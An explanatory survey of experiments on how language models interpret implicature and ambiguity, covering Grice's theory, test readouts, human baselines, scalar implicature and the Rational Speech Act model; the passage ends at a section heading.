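# How language models handle implicature and ambiguity: the experimental evidence

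## What implicature and ambiguity are

An implicature is something a speaker conveys without saying it. A sentence or request is ambiguous if it has two or more distinct readings. Philosophers and linguists have long studied both in human conversation, and researchers now also test how language models handle them. Language models, the computer programs behind chatbots and automated assistants, have learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. People leave much unsaid when they write to these systems, as they do with one another, and much of what they type can be read in more than one way.

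### What a speaker says and what a speaker means

Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and Barb answers, "I have to work." Alan understands her to mean that she isn't going, although her sentence doesn't mention the party. This example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, shows why the distinction between what a speaker says and what she implies matters outside philosophy. If Barb doesn't have to work, she has lied. If she does have to work but knows she will be at the party anyway, she may have misled Alan, but what she said is true. If Alan had asked what she was doing today, the same answer would have conveyed that she was going to work and nothing about a party.

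The philosopher Paul Grice coined the term "implicature." In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) tied what a speaker says closely to the conventional meaning of the words. But to know what a speaker said with "He is in the grip of a vice," a listener also has to know who "he" is, what time the sentence is about, and whether the vice is a bad habit or a tool. So a listener may have to resolve an ambiguity to know what the speaker said, before considering what the speaker implied.

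Grice explained how listeners understand more than the literal meaning of the words by assuming that speakers cooperate. People in a conversation expect each other to contribute what its purpose requires at that point. Grice called this expectation the Cooperative Principle and spelled it out in four groups of maxims. Quantity covers giving enough information but not too much, Quality covers truth and having evidence, Relation covers relevance, and Manner covers clarity, brevity and order. Grice saw talk as one kind of purposeful behaviour, and similar expectations apply to other kinds. If I am mending a car and need four screws, I expect my helper to hand me four, rather than two or six.

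Alan can work out what Barb means in the same way. She has said that she has to work, and nothing suggests that she has stopped cooperating. Her answer would be irrelevant to his question unless she thought that work ruled out the party. She knows that Alan can see this, and she has done nothing to stop him from concluding that she is not going, so that is what she means. Hardly anyone goes through these steps consciously. Grice accepted that a listener may grasp a conversational implicature by intuition, but he required that it be possible to work it out by argument.

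Barb's implicature is particularised, meaning it arises only in a specific context. A generalised implicature is one that a form of words usually carries unless something blocks it. Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, give an example in which one person asks "You know all these people?" and the other replies "Some." The reply means no, and a listener can understand that while knowing almost nothing about the people or the occasion. It is also a scalar implicature, the inference from a weaker word ("some", "or", "good") that the stronger one ("all", "and", "excellent") does not hold, roughly because a speaker in a position to use the stronger word would have used it. Context can block this inference. When someone asks "Do you know whether all athletes smoke?", the answer "Some athletes smoke" naturally conveys that the speaker doesn't know about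 the rest.

Two well-known weaknesses of Grice's account matter for anyone who wants to score a reading as right or wrong. First, it predicts implicatures that speakers almost never intend. The reasoning that takes a listener from "some" to "not all" would equally take the listener from "some" to "not several". Second, it often fails to determine a single implicature. Grice conceded that when an open list of explanations would square a remark with the Cooperative Principle, the implicature is just as indefinite. The cooperative assumption can also fail. A defendant who is asked whether he was in the bank on the day of the robbery may reply "I took my mother to the hospital that day", hoping that the jury will draw a false conclusion. He implies that he was elsewhere, though nobody need think he is cooperating. The theory is good at explaining implicatures that people have already recognised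 but much worse at predicting which ones they will recognise, so researchers cannot simply use it to compute the right answers for a test and have to ask people instead.

### Cancellation

A speaker can withdraw an implicature without self-contradiction. For example, "Some athletes smoke. Indeed, all do" is consistent, whereas "Some athletes smoke. Indeed, none do" is not, because the second sentence contradicts the literal meaning of the first. Similarly, if Barb had added "But I might be able to leave early", Alan would no longer have had grounds to count her out.

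The difference arises because the literal content comes from the meanings of the words, and a speaker who asserts the sentence is committed to it. The implicature also depends on the assumption that the speaker is following the Cooperative Principle in the expected way, and a speaker can always signal that this assumption fails. Grice distinguished cases where the speaker does this explicitly, by adding a clause, from cases where the context alone makes it clear. For example, if everyone present knows that the speaker has met only three athletes, "some" no longer suggests anything about the rest.

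Grice called an implicature conventional when it comes from the meaning of a particular word. In "He is an Englishman; he is, therefore, brave", the word "therefore" suggests that bravery follows from being English, and a speaker who asserts the sentence can't cancel that suggestion. The experiments on language models mostly concern conversational implicatures, which speakers can cancel.

Cancellation can be partial. Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, define it with probabilities. An utterance implicates a belief if, given the participants' shared assumptions, it makes that belief more probable than its negation. A later utterance cancels the belief if it makes the belief less probable. A drop from 0.9 to 0.6 would therefore count, even though the belief is still more likely than not. In one example, taken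 from a recorded telephone conversation, "Some places nail them for tax" suggests that not all places do. The researchers added the line "I think they all do that now", which weakens the suggestion without making the first remark false.

### Kinds of ambiguity, and two things that resemble it

A sentence can be ambiguous in several ways. Lexical ambiguity arises when a word has more than one meaning, as "bat" does. Structural ambiguity arises when words can be grouped in more than one way. A "superfluous hair remover" may be a device for removing superfluous hair or a hair remover that nobody needs. Scope ambiguity concerns which of two expressions governs the other. "Every woman squeezed a man" may mean that each woman squeezed a man, possibly a different one, or that they all squeezed the same man. Referential ambiguity concerns who or what an expression refers to. "Everyone loves his mother"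 may be about each person's own mother or one particular man's mother. All four examples come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011).

Vagueness differs from ambiguity. "Bald" has one meaning, but that meaning has no sharp boundary, so some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not. In *Ambiguity and vagueness*, Kennedy locates the uncertainty of a vague term in its actual meaning, whereas in ambiguity the uncertainty is about how one level of representation, such as a string of words, maps onto another.

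An underspecified sentence leaves out information, though its meaning may be clear. If a man with three sisters says "I am going to visit one of my sisters," his meaning is clear, but he hasn't said which sister. A request is underspecified when it lacks information needed to carry it out as intended. Context often supplies that information. A customer who orders filet mignon doesn't say whether it should be cooked, but would expect it cooked in a restaurant and raw at a butcher's shop. Everyday English tends to use "ambiguous" for underspecified requests too, but a listener resolves an ambiguous request by choosing between meanings and an underspecified one by finding the missing information.

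A sentence can also leave open what the speaker is using it to do. "Can you pick me up later?" may be a question about someone's plans, a request for a lift, or both. On the second reading it is an indirect request, which a speaker makes through a hint, question, stated need or observation instead of a command.

### Where implicature and ambiguity meet

The literal reading of an utterance is what the words alone commit the speaker to, and the pragmatic reading adds what the speaker implies. For "some", the literal reading is "some, possibly all" and the pragmatic reading is "some but not all". When an utterance permits both readings, the listener has to choose between them, much as with an ambiguous sentence, although the pragmatic reading comes from an inference rather than a second dictionary entry.

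Theorists can't always tell implicature from ambiguity. "John is going to invite Mary or Jane to the prom" would normally mean one of them and not both. Some theorists hold that English "or" has an inclusive and an exclusive sense, and others that "not both" is an implicature, but a listener would normally reach the same interpretation either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports the implicature view with the example "Jane will visit France or Germany this summer; indeed, she will drive through both", which contains no contradiction. The evidence against that view is that adding "or both" to such a sentence seems no more redundant than adding "but not both", when it should seem more redundant if "or" already allows for both.

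A sentence's possible readings are usually not equally likely. Grammar allows "Someone is in a car accident every 10 seconds" to mean that the same person is in every accident, but no one reads it that way. People usually give "some" its pragmatic reading, "some but not all", but a little context can lead them to the literal one, "some and possibly all".

### One instruction, read closely

Suppose a user types "Delete some of the old logs" to an assistant that controls a server. Logs are files in which programs record what they have done.

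Taken literally, the instruction requires the assistant to delete at least one old log and allows it to delete all of them. The likely implicature is that some old logs should remain. (Grice used the term only for cases where a speaker says that something is so, which excludes orders, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats what people convey through orders as similar in many important ways.) Context could cancel the implicature. For example, if the user adds, "In fact I don't need any of them", the assistant may delete them all.

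The word "old" is vague as a measure of age. A three-year-old log is old and this morning's is not, but last month's could be either. "The old logs" could also mean the logs of a server that the company has since replaced, whatever their dates, or a group of files that the user mentioned ten minutes ago. And "some" underspecifies how many files should be removed, and which ones.

A careful assistant would first look at what is easy to check, such as the dates and sizes of the files, any company rule about keeping records, and the earlier conversation. Sometimes that is enough. If the folder holds forty files from 2023 and six from this week, there isn't much doubt about which are old. If the user has just complained that the disk is full, "some" probably means enough to free up space. If doubt remains, the assistant can ask which reading the user meant. It can also do something reversible,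 such as moving the oldest files to an archive and telling the user the cutoff date it used.

Developers ask for roughly this. The *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, says an assistant should consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its literal wording. When the intent is unclear, the assistant should give a robust answer or make a safe guess, state its assumptions and ask where appropriate. OpenAI suggests backups and dry runs before irreversible steps. In one example, which is close to the case of the logs, a user asks the assistant to delete old promotional emails, and the approved reply proposes archiving them instead. OpenAI also wants models to avoid trivial questions. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company expects agents (models that carry out tasks with some independence) to fill in missing details themselves while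 controlling side effects.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, the equivalent document for the Claude models, says that Claude should read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". A user who asks for "a word that means happy" may well want several to choose from, and one who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed. Anthropic wants Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. Both documents describe intended behavior, and OpenAI states that its production models do not yet fully match its own document, so neither is evidence of how any model actually reads "some of the old logs".

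### Terms for models and tests

How an assistant reads such an instruction may depend on how its developer trained it. A base model is trained only to predict text. Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, is further training on examples of instructions with good responses. Preference tuning is further training towards responses that people prefer or that a second model, called a reward model, scores highly. Thinking is the text a reasoning model writes before it answers, which researchers also call its trace. Outsiders can't always read the trace. OpenAI, for example, shows at most a summary of the reasoning for some of its models.

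A readout is the way a test obtains an interpretation from a model. The test can compare probabilities, or it can have the model make a forced choice, answer freely or take an action. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, to find out what information they contain.

### Readers differ

People also differ in how they interpret the same reply. Ruis and colleagues asked twenty native English speakers whether the replies in 600 short exchanges, such as "Some" and "I have to work", meant yes or no. Five people judged each exchange. On average, their answers matched the dataset's label 86.2% of the time. Some mismatches were due to clearly wrong labels, and others to exchanges with more than one possible interpretation.

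Trained linguists also disagree about implicatures. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues had two professional linguists judge whether the proposed implicature in each of a batch of items was plausible. The linguists agreed on 85% of the items, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was only 0.34. The researchers attributed the low kappa to one verdict being far more common than the other, which makes chance agreement high. Ordinary readers used a seven-point scale to rate how likely each implied belief was, instead of answering yes or no, and the researchers then adjusted for differences in how people use such scales.

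The "correct" answer in this field is therefore often the reading that most people choose, or that a dataset's makers thought most people would choose. Someone who interprets "some" as "some, possibly all" has understood the English correctly but may still be marked wrong.

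## How tests measure which reading a model takes

Researchers cannot directly observe how a model interprets Barb's "I have to work", so they rely on indirect measures. The same model can do well on one measure and badly on another with the same sentences, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which measure produced it.

### Comparing probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and multiplying the probabilities of the words in a text gives the probability of the whole text. Ruis and colleagues used this to test implicature without asking the model a question. They wrote a sentence in which Esther invites Juan to a party, Juan answers that he has to work, and the ending is "which means no". They then made a second version ending in "yes". The model passed if it gave the "no" version the higher probability. Because only the last word differs,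 length and topic can't affect the comparison, although a general preference for "yes" or "no" still can.

The test is lenient, as Ruis and colleagues acknowledge. A model passes if "no" is more probable than "yes", even if some third word is far more probable than either. They accepted this because the sentence has many sensible continuations and they couldn't add up the probabilities of them all. A pass therefore shows which of two given interpretations the model gives a higher probability, perhaps only slightly, but not that it would have produced that interpretation on its own.

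The comparison gets harder when the interpretations are whole sentences. If every word has a probability of one half, a three-word sentence has a probability of 1/8 and a ten-word sentence 1/1,024, so the shorter sentence scores higher regardless of its meaning. Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust*, describe the usual corrections. One is to average over the words, often using surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability. Another is to compare a sentence's probability after the story with its probability without it, which corrects for some sentences being common in any context.

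Developers of closed models often don't release these probabilities. Ruis and colleagues had none for GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, so they told those two models to answer yes or no and scored the answers. Their results for different models therefore come from different methods. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues estimated the probabilities for closed models by asking each question ten times and counting the answers. This method is too coarse to detect some cancellations reliably. If the probability of "True" fell from 0.97 to 0.93, the model could easily answer "True" all ten times both before and after the fall.

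### Questions with fixed answers

In a yes/no or multiple-choice test, the model reads the exchange, a question about it and a list of answers, and the researchers record which answer it picks. This works with any model, and well-chosen wrong answers can show what kind of mistake it made. Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026) labelled the wrong answers in advance for six of the eight phenomena in *PILAPS*, a test with 1,886 items in English and Mandarin Chinese. One wrong answer might reflect a literal reading, another might reflect a wrong inference, and another might only mention something from the story. These labels help distinguish a model that often reads too literally from one that overinterprets.

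A model may also recognise an implied meaning in a list of answers when it would never have thought of that meaning itself. The wording of the options affects which one it chooses, too. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, compared questions with the neutral options A and B to the same questions with "yes" and "no". In English, switching to yes/no raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by between 31% and 203%, depending on the model. On a test of indirect refusals, where "no" is usually right, a bias towards "no" would look like pragmatic skill.

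A model can also score low because it answers in the wrong format. In one reasoning task from a 2026 study by Sieker and Zarrieß, *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 5% at judging conclusions. The researchers' software could read only about 5% of its answers, so the score barely measures its ability to judge.

### Cho's comparison of probabilities and questions

In 2023, Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy compared measuring a model's probabilities with asking it questions, on tasks such as word prediction and grammaticality. The two methods often disagreed, and measuring probabilities generally gave better results, which suggested that a model can have linguistic knowledge that doesn't show in its answers. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Cho, 2026) extended the comparison to scalar implicature.

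Cho took 60 pairs of weaker and stronger words, such as "good" and "excellent" or "warm" and "hot", from an earlier experiment with people, and used GPT-4o to write 100 sentences for each pair, such as "The movie is good", for a total of 6,000 items. Cho tested three sizes of Flan-T5 and three of Qwen2, the largest with 7 billion parameters. All of these models are small and old compared with the ones people now use.

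For the direct measure, Cho compared the probabilities of "The movie is not excellent" and "The movie is excellent" after "The movie is good". For the other measure, Cho asked the model what it could conclude, in three formats: a plain question, the same question after an opening line about being a helpful writing assistant, and a version with the candidate sentence before the question. In Experiment A, each prompt contained one candidate and the model answered yes or no. It passed if "Yes" was more probable for "not excellent" than for "excellent". In Experiment B, each prompt contained both candidates and the model answered 1 or 2.

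Direct probabilities gave lower accuracy than questions in nearly every case, the opposite of what Hu and Levy had found. The exceptions were some of the smaller Flan-T5 models in Experiment A. Correlations between the two measures were typically about 0.10 to 0.25, and some were near zero or negative. Even at a correlation of 0.25, the measures share only about 6% of their variation (0.25 squared). None of the three question formats was consistently best. Accuracy was much higher in Experiment B, where the model saw both candidates together.

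Accuracy alone can't show whether a model reads these words as people do, because people draw some of these inferences more often than others. They often infer "not all" from "some" but much less often infer "not hot" from "warm", a pattern linguists call scalar diversity. A model that reads the words as people do should vary in the same way. Most of the Flan-T5 results did. The Qwen2 results did too on many of the yes/no questions, but when the models had to answer 1 or 2, their results were flat across the 60 word pairs in eight of the nine combinations of model and question format.

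These flat results may have little to do with implicature. In Cho's templates the pragmatic reading is always option 1, so a model that answered "1" every time would score 100% and show no difference between "some" and "warm". Experiment B also has no right answer for a literal reader, because "The movie is good", taken literally, leaves open whether the movie is excellent. The direct measure compares a sentence containing "not" with a shorter one without it. An enthusiastic reviewer might also follow "The movie is good" with "The movie is excellent", which would lower the direct score of a model that understood "good".

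Cho concludes that neither method can establish by itself whether a model has pragmatic competence, and the problems with both measures support that conclusion. The older comparison by Tsvilodub and colleagues also supports it. They scored four models, including GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct and LLaMA-2, with five methods on the same stories about irony, indirect speech, metaphor and other phenomena. Scoring the label of each option (A, B and so on) worked best for three of the models, while GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct did slightly better when it answered freely. For text-davinci-002, the best method varied by phenomenon. The choice of method seemed to matter more for the weaker models. A research team could therefore unintentionally make a model look better or worse by choosing one method over another.

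### Free answers

An open-ended answer can reveal a reading that the test did not offer as an option. Ruis and colleagues open their paper with an example in which GPT-3, asked "Have you seen my phone?", replied "Yes, I have seen your phone." The reply answers the literal question but ignores the person's obvious wish to find the phone.

Researchers then have to classify each answer. Tsvilodub and colleagues did this by hand, which is slow, so many researchers now use a second model. How well this works depends on the grader's task. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, had frontier models state in their own words what they would do in moral dilemmas, and had other models record the decision. Graders from two model families agreed on 99.3% of the answers, and disagreed only about whether an answer committed to a decision at all.

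The answers in Huang's test state a decision outright, though. Sieker and Zarrieß gave graders a subtler task, deciding whether an answer accepted a false assumption in the user's question, rejected it, or left the matter unclear. GPT-4o matched the human labels on 78% of the answers in one German dataset and 63% in another. Implicature is probably harder to grade than Huang's answers but easier than Sieker and Zarrieß's. "Barb isn't going" is easy to classify, but "Barb may be busy that evening" could be a cautious version of the pragmatic reading or a restatement of the literal one.

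### Judging and producing

Even a reliable test of interpretation may not predict how a model talks. Sieker and Zarrieß tested this by giving 14 models the same material in two roles. As listeners, the models judged whether a sentence or reply was appropriate, and as speakers they had to produce an appropriate one. One task was the false-assumption task, run with three of the models, and another was deductive reasoning. The third used the rule that people say "the sun" and not "a sun" because "a" would suggest that there are several. None of the tasks was about implicature, but the third is the closest to scalar implicature because it also depends on what a speaker conveys by choosing the weaker of two words.

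In that task, the models either judged a completed German sentence or filled a gap with one of two given words. Ten of the 14 models were better at judging than at filling the gap. The table shows the accuracy of six of them.

| Model | Judging | Producing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-14B | 98% | 42% |
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 67% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82% | 100% |

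Most of the gap came from sentences that called for "the". Models tended to write "a" by default, and most of them chose "the" no more often than chance, even though they almost always judged correctly that "a" was wrong. Judging an item correctly didn't make a model more likely to fill it in correctly. GPT-4o filled in the right word for 64% of the items it had judged correctly and for all of the few it had judged wrongly.

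The false-assumption results look similar but are weaker evidence. In one dataset, Mistral-7B rejected the false assumption in 2% of its own replies and labelled 33% of replies correctly. Sieker and Zarrieß count this as a large advantage for judging, but guessing among the three labels would also give about 33%. On the task with "a" and "the", GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest models in the study, were better at producing than at judging. A model's score on one role therefore can't be used as a measure of the other. It is unclear whether today's best models are still better at judging than at producing, and the study didn't test this for implicature.

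### Actions and executed code

The most practical way to measure a model's reading is to observe what it does. Cao and colleagues point out that a model that takes an indirect refusal literally may go ahead with a request that the person has just turned down. Such a test gives the model an instruction and some tools, then records the result. For "Delete some of the old logs", the researchers would check which files are left. If the model writes code, they can run it and compare the output with what they expected.

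An action shows consequences that an answer doesn't, but the same action may fit several readings. If a model told to delete some of the old logs deletes half of them, it has satisfied both "some but not all" and "some, possibly all". If it deletes all of them, it may have read "some" literally, or it may have read the word correctly and made a mistake in the command. The remaining files also don't show whether the model noticed an ambiguity and guessed or never noticed it. If a benchmark stores only one expected result, code based on another sensible reading fails. To separate these cases, researchers have to design the situation so that each reading leads to a different action, and allow a clarifying question as a possible outcome.

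### The human baseline

Researchers usually compare a model's score with a human score, which they compute in different ways. In the study by Ruis and colleagues, individual people averaged 86.2% accuracy, and the best scored 92%. A model that scored 89% would therefore be more accurate than the average participant but less accurate than the best one. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues averaged five people's ratings of each item before deciding whether "humans" got it right, which reduces the effect of individual mistakes. If five people each independently choose the expected reading 80% of the time, a majority of them will choose it 94% of the time, so a model has to be more accurate to match the group than to match any one member.

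The human averages also measure something slightly different from the models' scores. The researchers counted a person as recognising a belief if they rated it as more likely than their own average across all items, about half of which included a line cancelling the implicature. A model had to assign the belief a higher probability than its negation.

Human baselines often rest on few people. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Conversational Implicature*, Yue and colleagues (2024) reported human accuracy of 93.1% on their questions from a Chinese sitcom, which they call an approximation because ten undergraduates each answered only 32 of the 200 questions. Cao and colleagues used ten speakers of each language, all from the University of Cambridge, and left these speakers' results out of their statistical tests.

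Raw agreement between two people and Cohen's kappa can give very different impressions of how clear the items are. Kappa is (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the share of items on which the two people agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues' two linguists agreed on 85% of items with a kappa of 0.34, which implies chance agreement of about 77%. If chance agreement had been 50%, as it is when both verdicts are equally common, the same 85% would have given a kappa of 0.70.

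More fundamentally, many items have no single right answer. In *Conversational Implicatures through the Lens of LLMs*, Lombardi and Lenci (2026) criticise studies that assume one "correct" interpretation, because people's interpretations of implicatures vary widely. They built a dataset with eight types of implicature and argue for evaluation methods that account for this variation. In an earlier talk, *Evaluating Conversational Implicatures in Large Language Models* (2025), they described 708 handwritten items and a comparison of multiple-choice, probability and open-ended tests against judgments from people recruited online.

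Suppose that 60% of people take a remark as a refusal, and a test counts that reading as correct. A model that always takes the remark as a refusal scores 100% and the average person scores 60%, even though the model has missed that the remark is unclear. *On the Same Wavelength?* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence that models do this. In a communication game, the models' answers were generally spread less widely over the possible interpretations than people's were. Dropping the unclear items from a test doesn't solve the problem. Ruis and colleagues criticise an earlier implicature test for doing so, since it probably makes models look better than they would be in ordinary conversation.

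The wording of the question changes human results too. Participants in an experiment in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation* (2026) mostly gave literal and implied interpretations similar ratings, whereas people in another experiment preferred one interpretation. The researchers suspect that the literal interpretations got high ratings because they were still true. The ratings may also be noisy, since 83% of the participants failed an attention check. A claim that a model has reached "human level" is therefore meaningful only for particular people answering the same question about the same items. A broader claim would also require the model to be unsure where people are divided.

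### Controls

The order of the answers is the easiest to control. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues asked each question with "True" and "False" in both orders and averaged the results. Researchers can also reverse the question. A model might answer "yes" 90% of the time to "Is Barb staying away?" but "no" only 50% of the time to "Is Barb going?", although both answers express the same interpretation. The average, 70%, is a better estimate of how strongly the model favours that interpretation than either figure alone, and the 40-point gap comes from the form of the question.

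Huang applied this logic to ten frontier models across about 1.35 million answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking had a bias of 0.70 towards the word "no" and 0.21 towards whichever answer came last, on a scale where the largest possible bias is 1. Reversing the questions and the answer order reveals both biases. But GPT-5.6-Luna, which looked nearly unbiased on that check, had a bias of 0.42 towards agreeing with whatever the question proposed. Huang could only detect this by replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B and varying which label meant what. The questions were about moral dilemmas, so the sizes may differ for implicature, but a yes/no test of implicature has the same structure.

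A test needs several prompt wordings because any one may happen to suit a particular model. Cao and colleagues averaged over three, and Ruis and colleagues used six. When the models in the Ruis study saw no worked examples, the standard deviation of accuracy across the six wordings was 5.9 percentage points for ChatGPT and 1.8 for GPT-4, so a difference of a few points between two models on a single prompt may mean nothing. The wordings should also avoid teaching the task. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) found that adding summaries of Grice's maxims and a rival theory to the prompt helped. Such a prompt measures what a model can do after a short lesson in pragmatics, which few users give before they hint at something.

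Unambiguous control items show whether a model can do the task at all. If it misreads "No, I'm not going", its failure on "I have to work" is little evidence of how it handles implicature. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues included such a control in their cancellation test, replacing subtle cancelling remarks with explicit denials of the implied belief. Models still missed some of these, which suggests that part of their difficulty was with negation. An equally useful control checks that a model that answers "not all" after "some" stops doing so when the sentence contains "all" instead.

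Finally, researchers should check what the model answers without seeing the utterance. "Not all places tax them" sounds plausible whether or not anyone has said that some places do. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues removed both the context and the utterance and asked only about the belief, and two models still gave the expected answer to every "some" item. A model could therefore get a perfect score on those items while ignoring the utterance. Researchers should measure how much the utterance changes the model's answer.

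## Scalar implicature and the word "some"

The inference from "some" to "not all" is the textbook example of scalar implicature, and it is simple enough that we can trace every step of a listener's reasoning.

### From "some" to "not all"

Alice says "Some of the students passed the exam", and Bob concludes that not all of them did. *Expectations over Unspoken Alternatives Predict Pragmatic Inferences* (Hu, Levy and colleagues, 2023) lists the three assumptions behind his conclusion: speakers generally try to be informative, Alice knows how every student did, and "All of the students passed" would have been relevant and more informative. Alice would therefore have said "all" if everyone had passed, so she presumably believes that not everyone did.

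The conclusion weakens if any of these assumptions is false. If Alice has seen only half the results, Bob can't conclude that anyone failed. If Bob only wanted to know whether anyone had passed, Alice didn't need to say whether all of them had, so he can't infer much from her saying "some".

### The Rational Speech Act model

The Rational Speech Act model, which goes back to work by Michael Frank and Noah Goodman in 2012, describes this reasoning mathematically. In the model, a listener reasons about a speaker, who reasons about a simpler listener who takes words literally.

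Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In one, all the students passed, and in the other, some but not all did. Alice can say "some" or "all".

The literal listener only rules out worlds in which the sentence is false. "All" is true in just one world, so that world gets probability 1. "Some" is true in both, so each keeps its probability of 0.5 and the listener gains no evidence for "not all".

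The speaker knows which world she is in and prefers the sentence that would point the literal listener to it. Each sentence gets a score, which is the probability that the literal listener would give the true world, raised to the power of a number called the speaker's rationality. She then chooses each sentence in proportion to its score. With rationality 1:

- If all the students passed, "some" scores 0.5 and "all" scores 1, so she says "some" with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 1) = 1/3.
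- If only some passed, "some" scores 0.5 and "all" scores 0, so she says "some" with probability 1.

The pragmatic listener hears "some" and uses Bayes' rule to infer what the speaker meant. The probability of "not all" is (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/3) = 0.75.

With rationality 4, the speaker more strongly prefers the more informative word. If all the students passed, "some" scores 0.5⁴ = 0.0625 against 1 for "all", so she says "some" with probability 0.0625 / 1.0625, or about 0.059. The probability of "not all" becomes 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.059), or about 0.94. It stays below 1 however high the rationality is, so Alice can still add "in fact, all of them did".

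These figures depend on the modeller's assumptions about Bob's prior beliefs and the sentences available to Alice. If Bob had started out 90% sure that everyone passed, then even with rationality 4, "some" would raise the probability of "not all" only from 0.10 to about 0.22. If Alice could also say "some but not all" at no extra effort, the probability of "not all" would fall back to 0.5, because she would have a clear sentence for each world and "some" would favour neither. Hu and colleagues describe theories that avoid this problem by excluding alternatives more complex than the sentence the speaker used.

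Modellers often write the list of alternatives by hand. In *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning*, Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026) had language models write it for three other pragmatic tasks. The models proposed suitable alternatives but were worse at judging them by formal criteria, so skill at one step of the derivation doesn't guarantee skill at the next.

### Scalar diversity in people

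Scalar diversity was large in the experiments that Hu and colleagues analysed. Participants read a short statement such as "This student is intelligent" and said whether they would conclude that, according to the speaker, she is not brilliant. In a 2016 study by Bob van Tiel and colleagues, the share who said yes ranged from 4% for the pair "ugly" and "hideous" to 100% for "sometimes" and "always".

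"Some" is near the top of this range. For a weak pair, "ugly" and "hideous" are a safer example than the usual "warm" and "hot". *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (Cho, 2026) cites van Tiel's study for the claim that "warm" rarely suggests "not hot", but its own grading of 121 pairs by strength puts "warm" and "hot" in the second strongest of five groups.

The inference also varies from one use of "some" to another. Judith Degen took 1,363 sentences containing "some" from recorded telephone conversations and asked people how similar each was to a version with "some, but not all". People rated the two versions as similar for "I like some country music", but as much less similar for a sentence about helping people "appreciate some of the things that we have here", where the speaker wasn't concerned with how many things.

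One explanation is that listeners can't be sure which stronger word the speaker had in mind. In the Rational Speech Act model, with rationality still at 4, the probability that the stronger word doesn't hold drops from 0.94 to about 0.65 if there is only an even chance that the speaker considered that word. If the chance is one in ten, the probability drops to 0.52, hardly higher than before the speaker said anything.

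Hu and colleagues tested a version of this idea on human data. They put each pair of words into a frame such as "This student is intelligent, but not ...", and used language models to measure how expected the stronger word was as the next word. For "some" and "all", people drew the inference more strongly in contexts where "all" was more expected. Across 148 other pairs, the expectedness of the exact word was a less reliable predictor. An average over many candidate words, with more weight on those close in meaning to the stronger word, worked better. After "big, but not", for instance, a listener may expect some word for "very big" without expecting "enormous" in particular.

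This is evidence about people, with language models used as a measuring tool. A model's word predictions can track when people infer "not all" even if its answers to direct questions wouldn't reflect that inference.

### Why the gradient matters

A model that always inferred the negation of the stronger word would get a perfect score on many tests of scalar implicature, but it would misread a lot of ordinary English. If a tenant wrote that a flat was dirty when she moved in, an assistant that summarised this as "dirty but not filthy" would be adding a claim she didn't make. "Dirty" and "filthy" are in the weakest of Cho's five groups. A good model should infer "not all" from "some" most of the time, infer "not hideous" from "ugly" hardly ever, and draw the inference at a rate between these for pairs on which people are divided.

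Some tests can't detect this. In *Probing Large Language Models for Scalar Adjective Lexical Semantics*, Lin, Altshuler and Pierrehumbert (2024) reduced about 40 people's answers for each item to a single yes or no before comparing them with GPT-4, Falcon and Flan-T5. This scoring gives a pair that 55% of people strengthen the same label as one that 95% strengthen. Cho's comparison of readouts found a gradient in some question formats and a flat line in others, so the way researchers ask also matters.

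### Steering a model's activations

Cho's steering study looked for the gradient inside four open models, Llama 3, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and OLMo. Activation steering adds a vector to a model's activations to shift them in a chosen direction. For each pair, Cho took three sentences, such as "Some pets prefer to sleep in the sun" and the same sentence with "all" and with "not all". Cho subtracted the model's activations for the "all" sentence from those for the "not all" sentence to get a direction from "all" to "not all". Cho then moved the activations for the "some" sentence along that direction, and counted the result as pragmatic if it ended up closer to "not all" than to "all".

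Without steering, few sentences counted as pragmatic. When Cho steered every pair by the same amount, many more did, but the differences between pairs disappeared. The correlation between each pair's results before and after steering ranged from −0.02 to 0.05 across the four models. When Cho steered the stronger pairs further than the weaker ones, the number of pragmatic results still rose, and the correlation ranged from 0.27 to 0.39.

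The experiment doesn't establish Cho's conclusion that the models' internal representations encode graded sensitivity to these words. Cho used each pair's grade to set how far to push it, so at least some of the gradient in the results comes from that choice. Moving a vector towards "not all" also makes it more similar to "not all" almost by construction. And the models never answered a question or generated any text from the altered activations, so it's unknown whether steering would have changed their output. The result for equal steering is more useful, as a warning that a method which makes a model uniformly more pragmatic can erase the distinctions people make.

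### "Some" in entailment tasks

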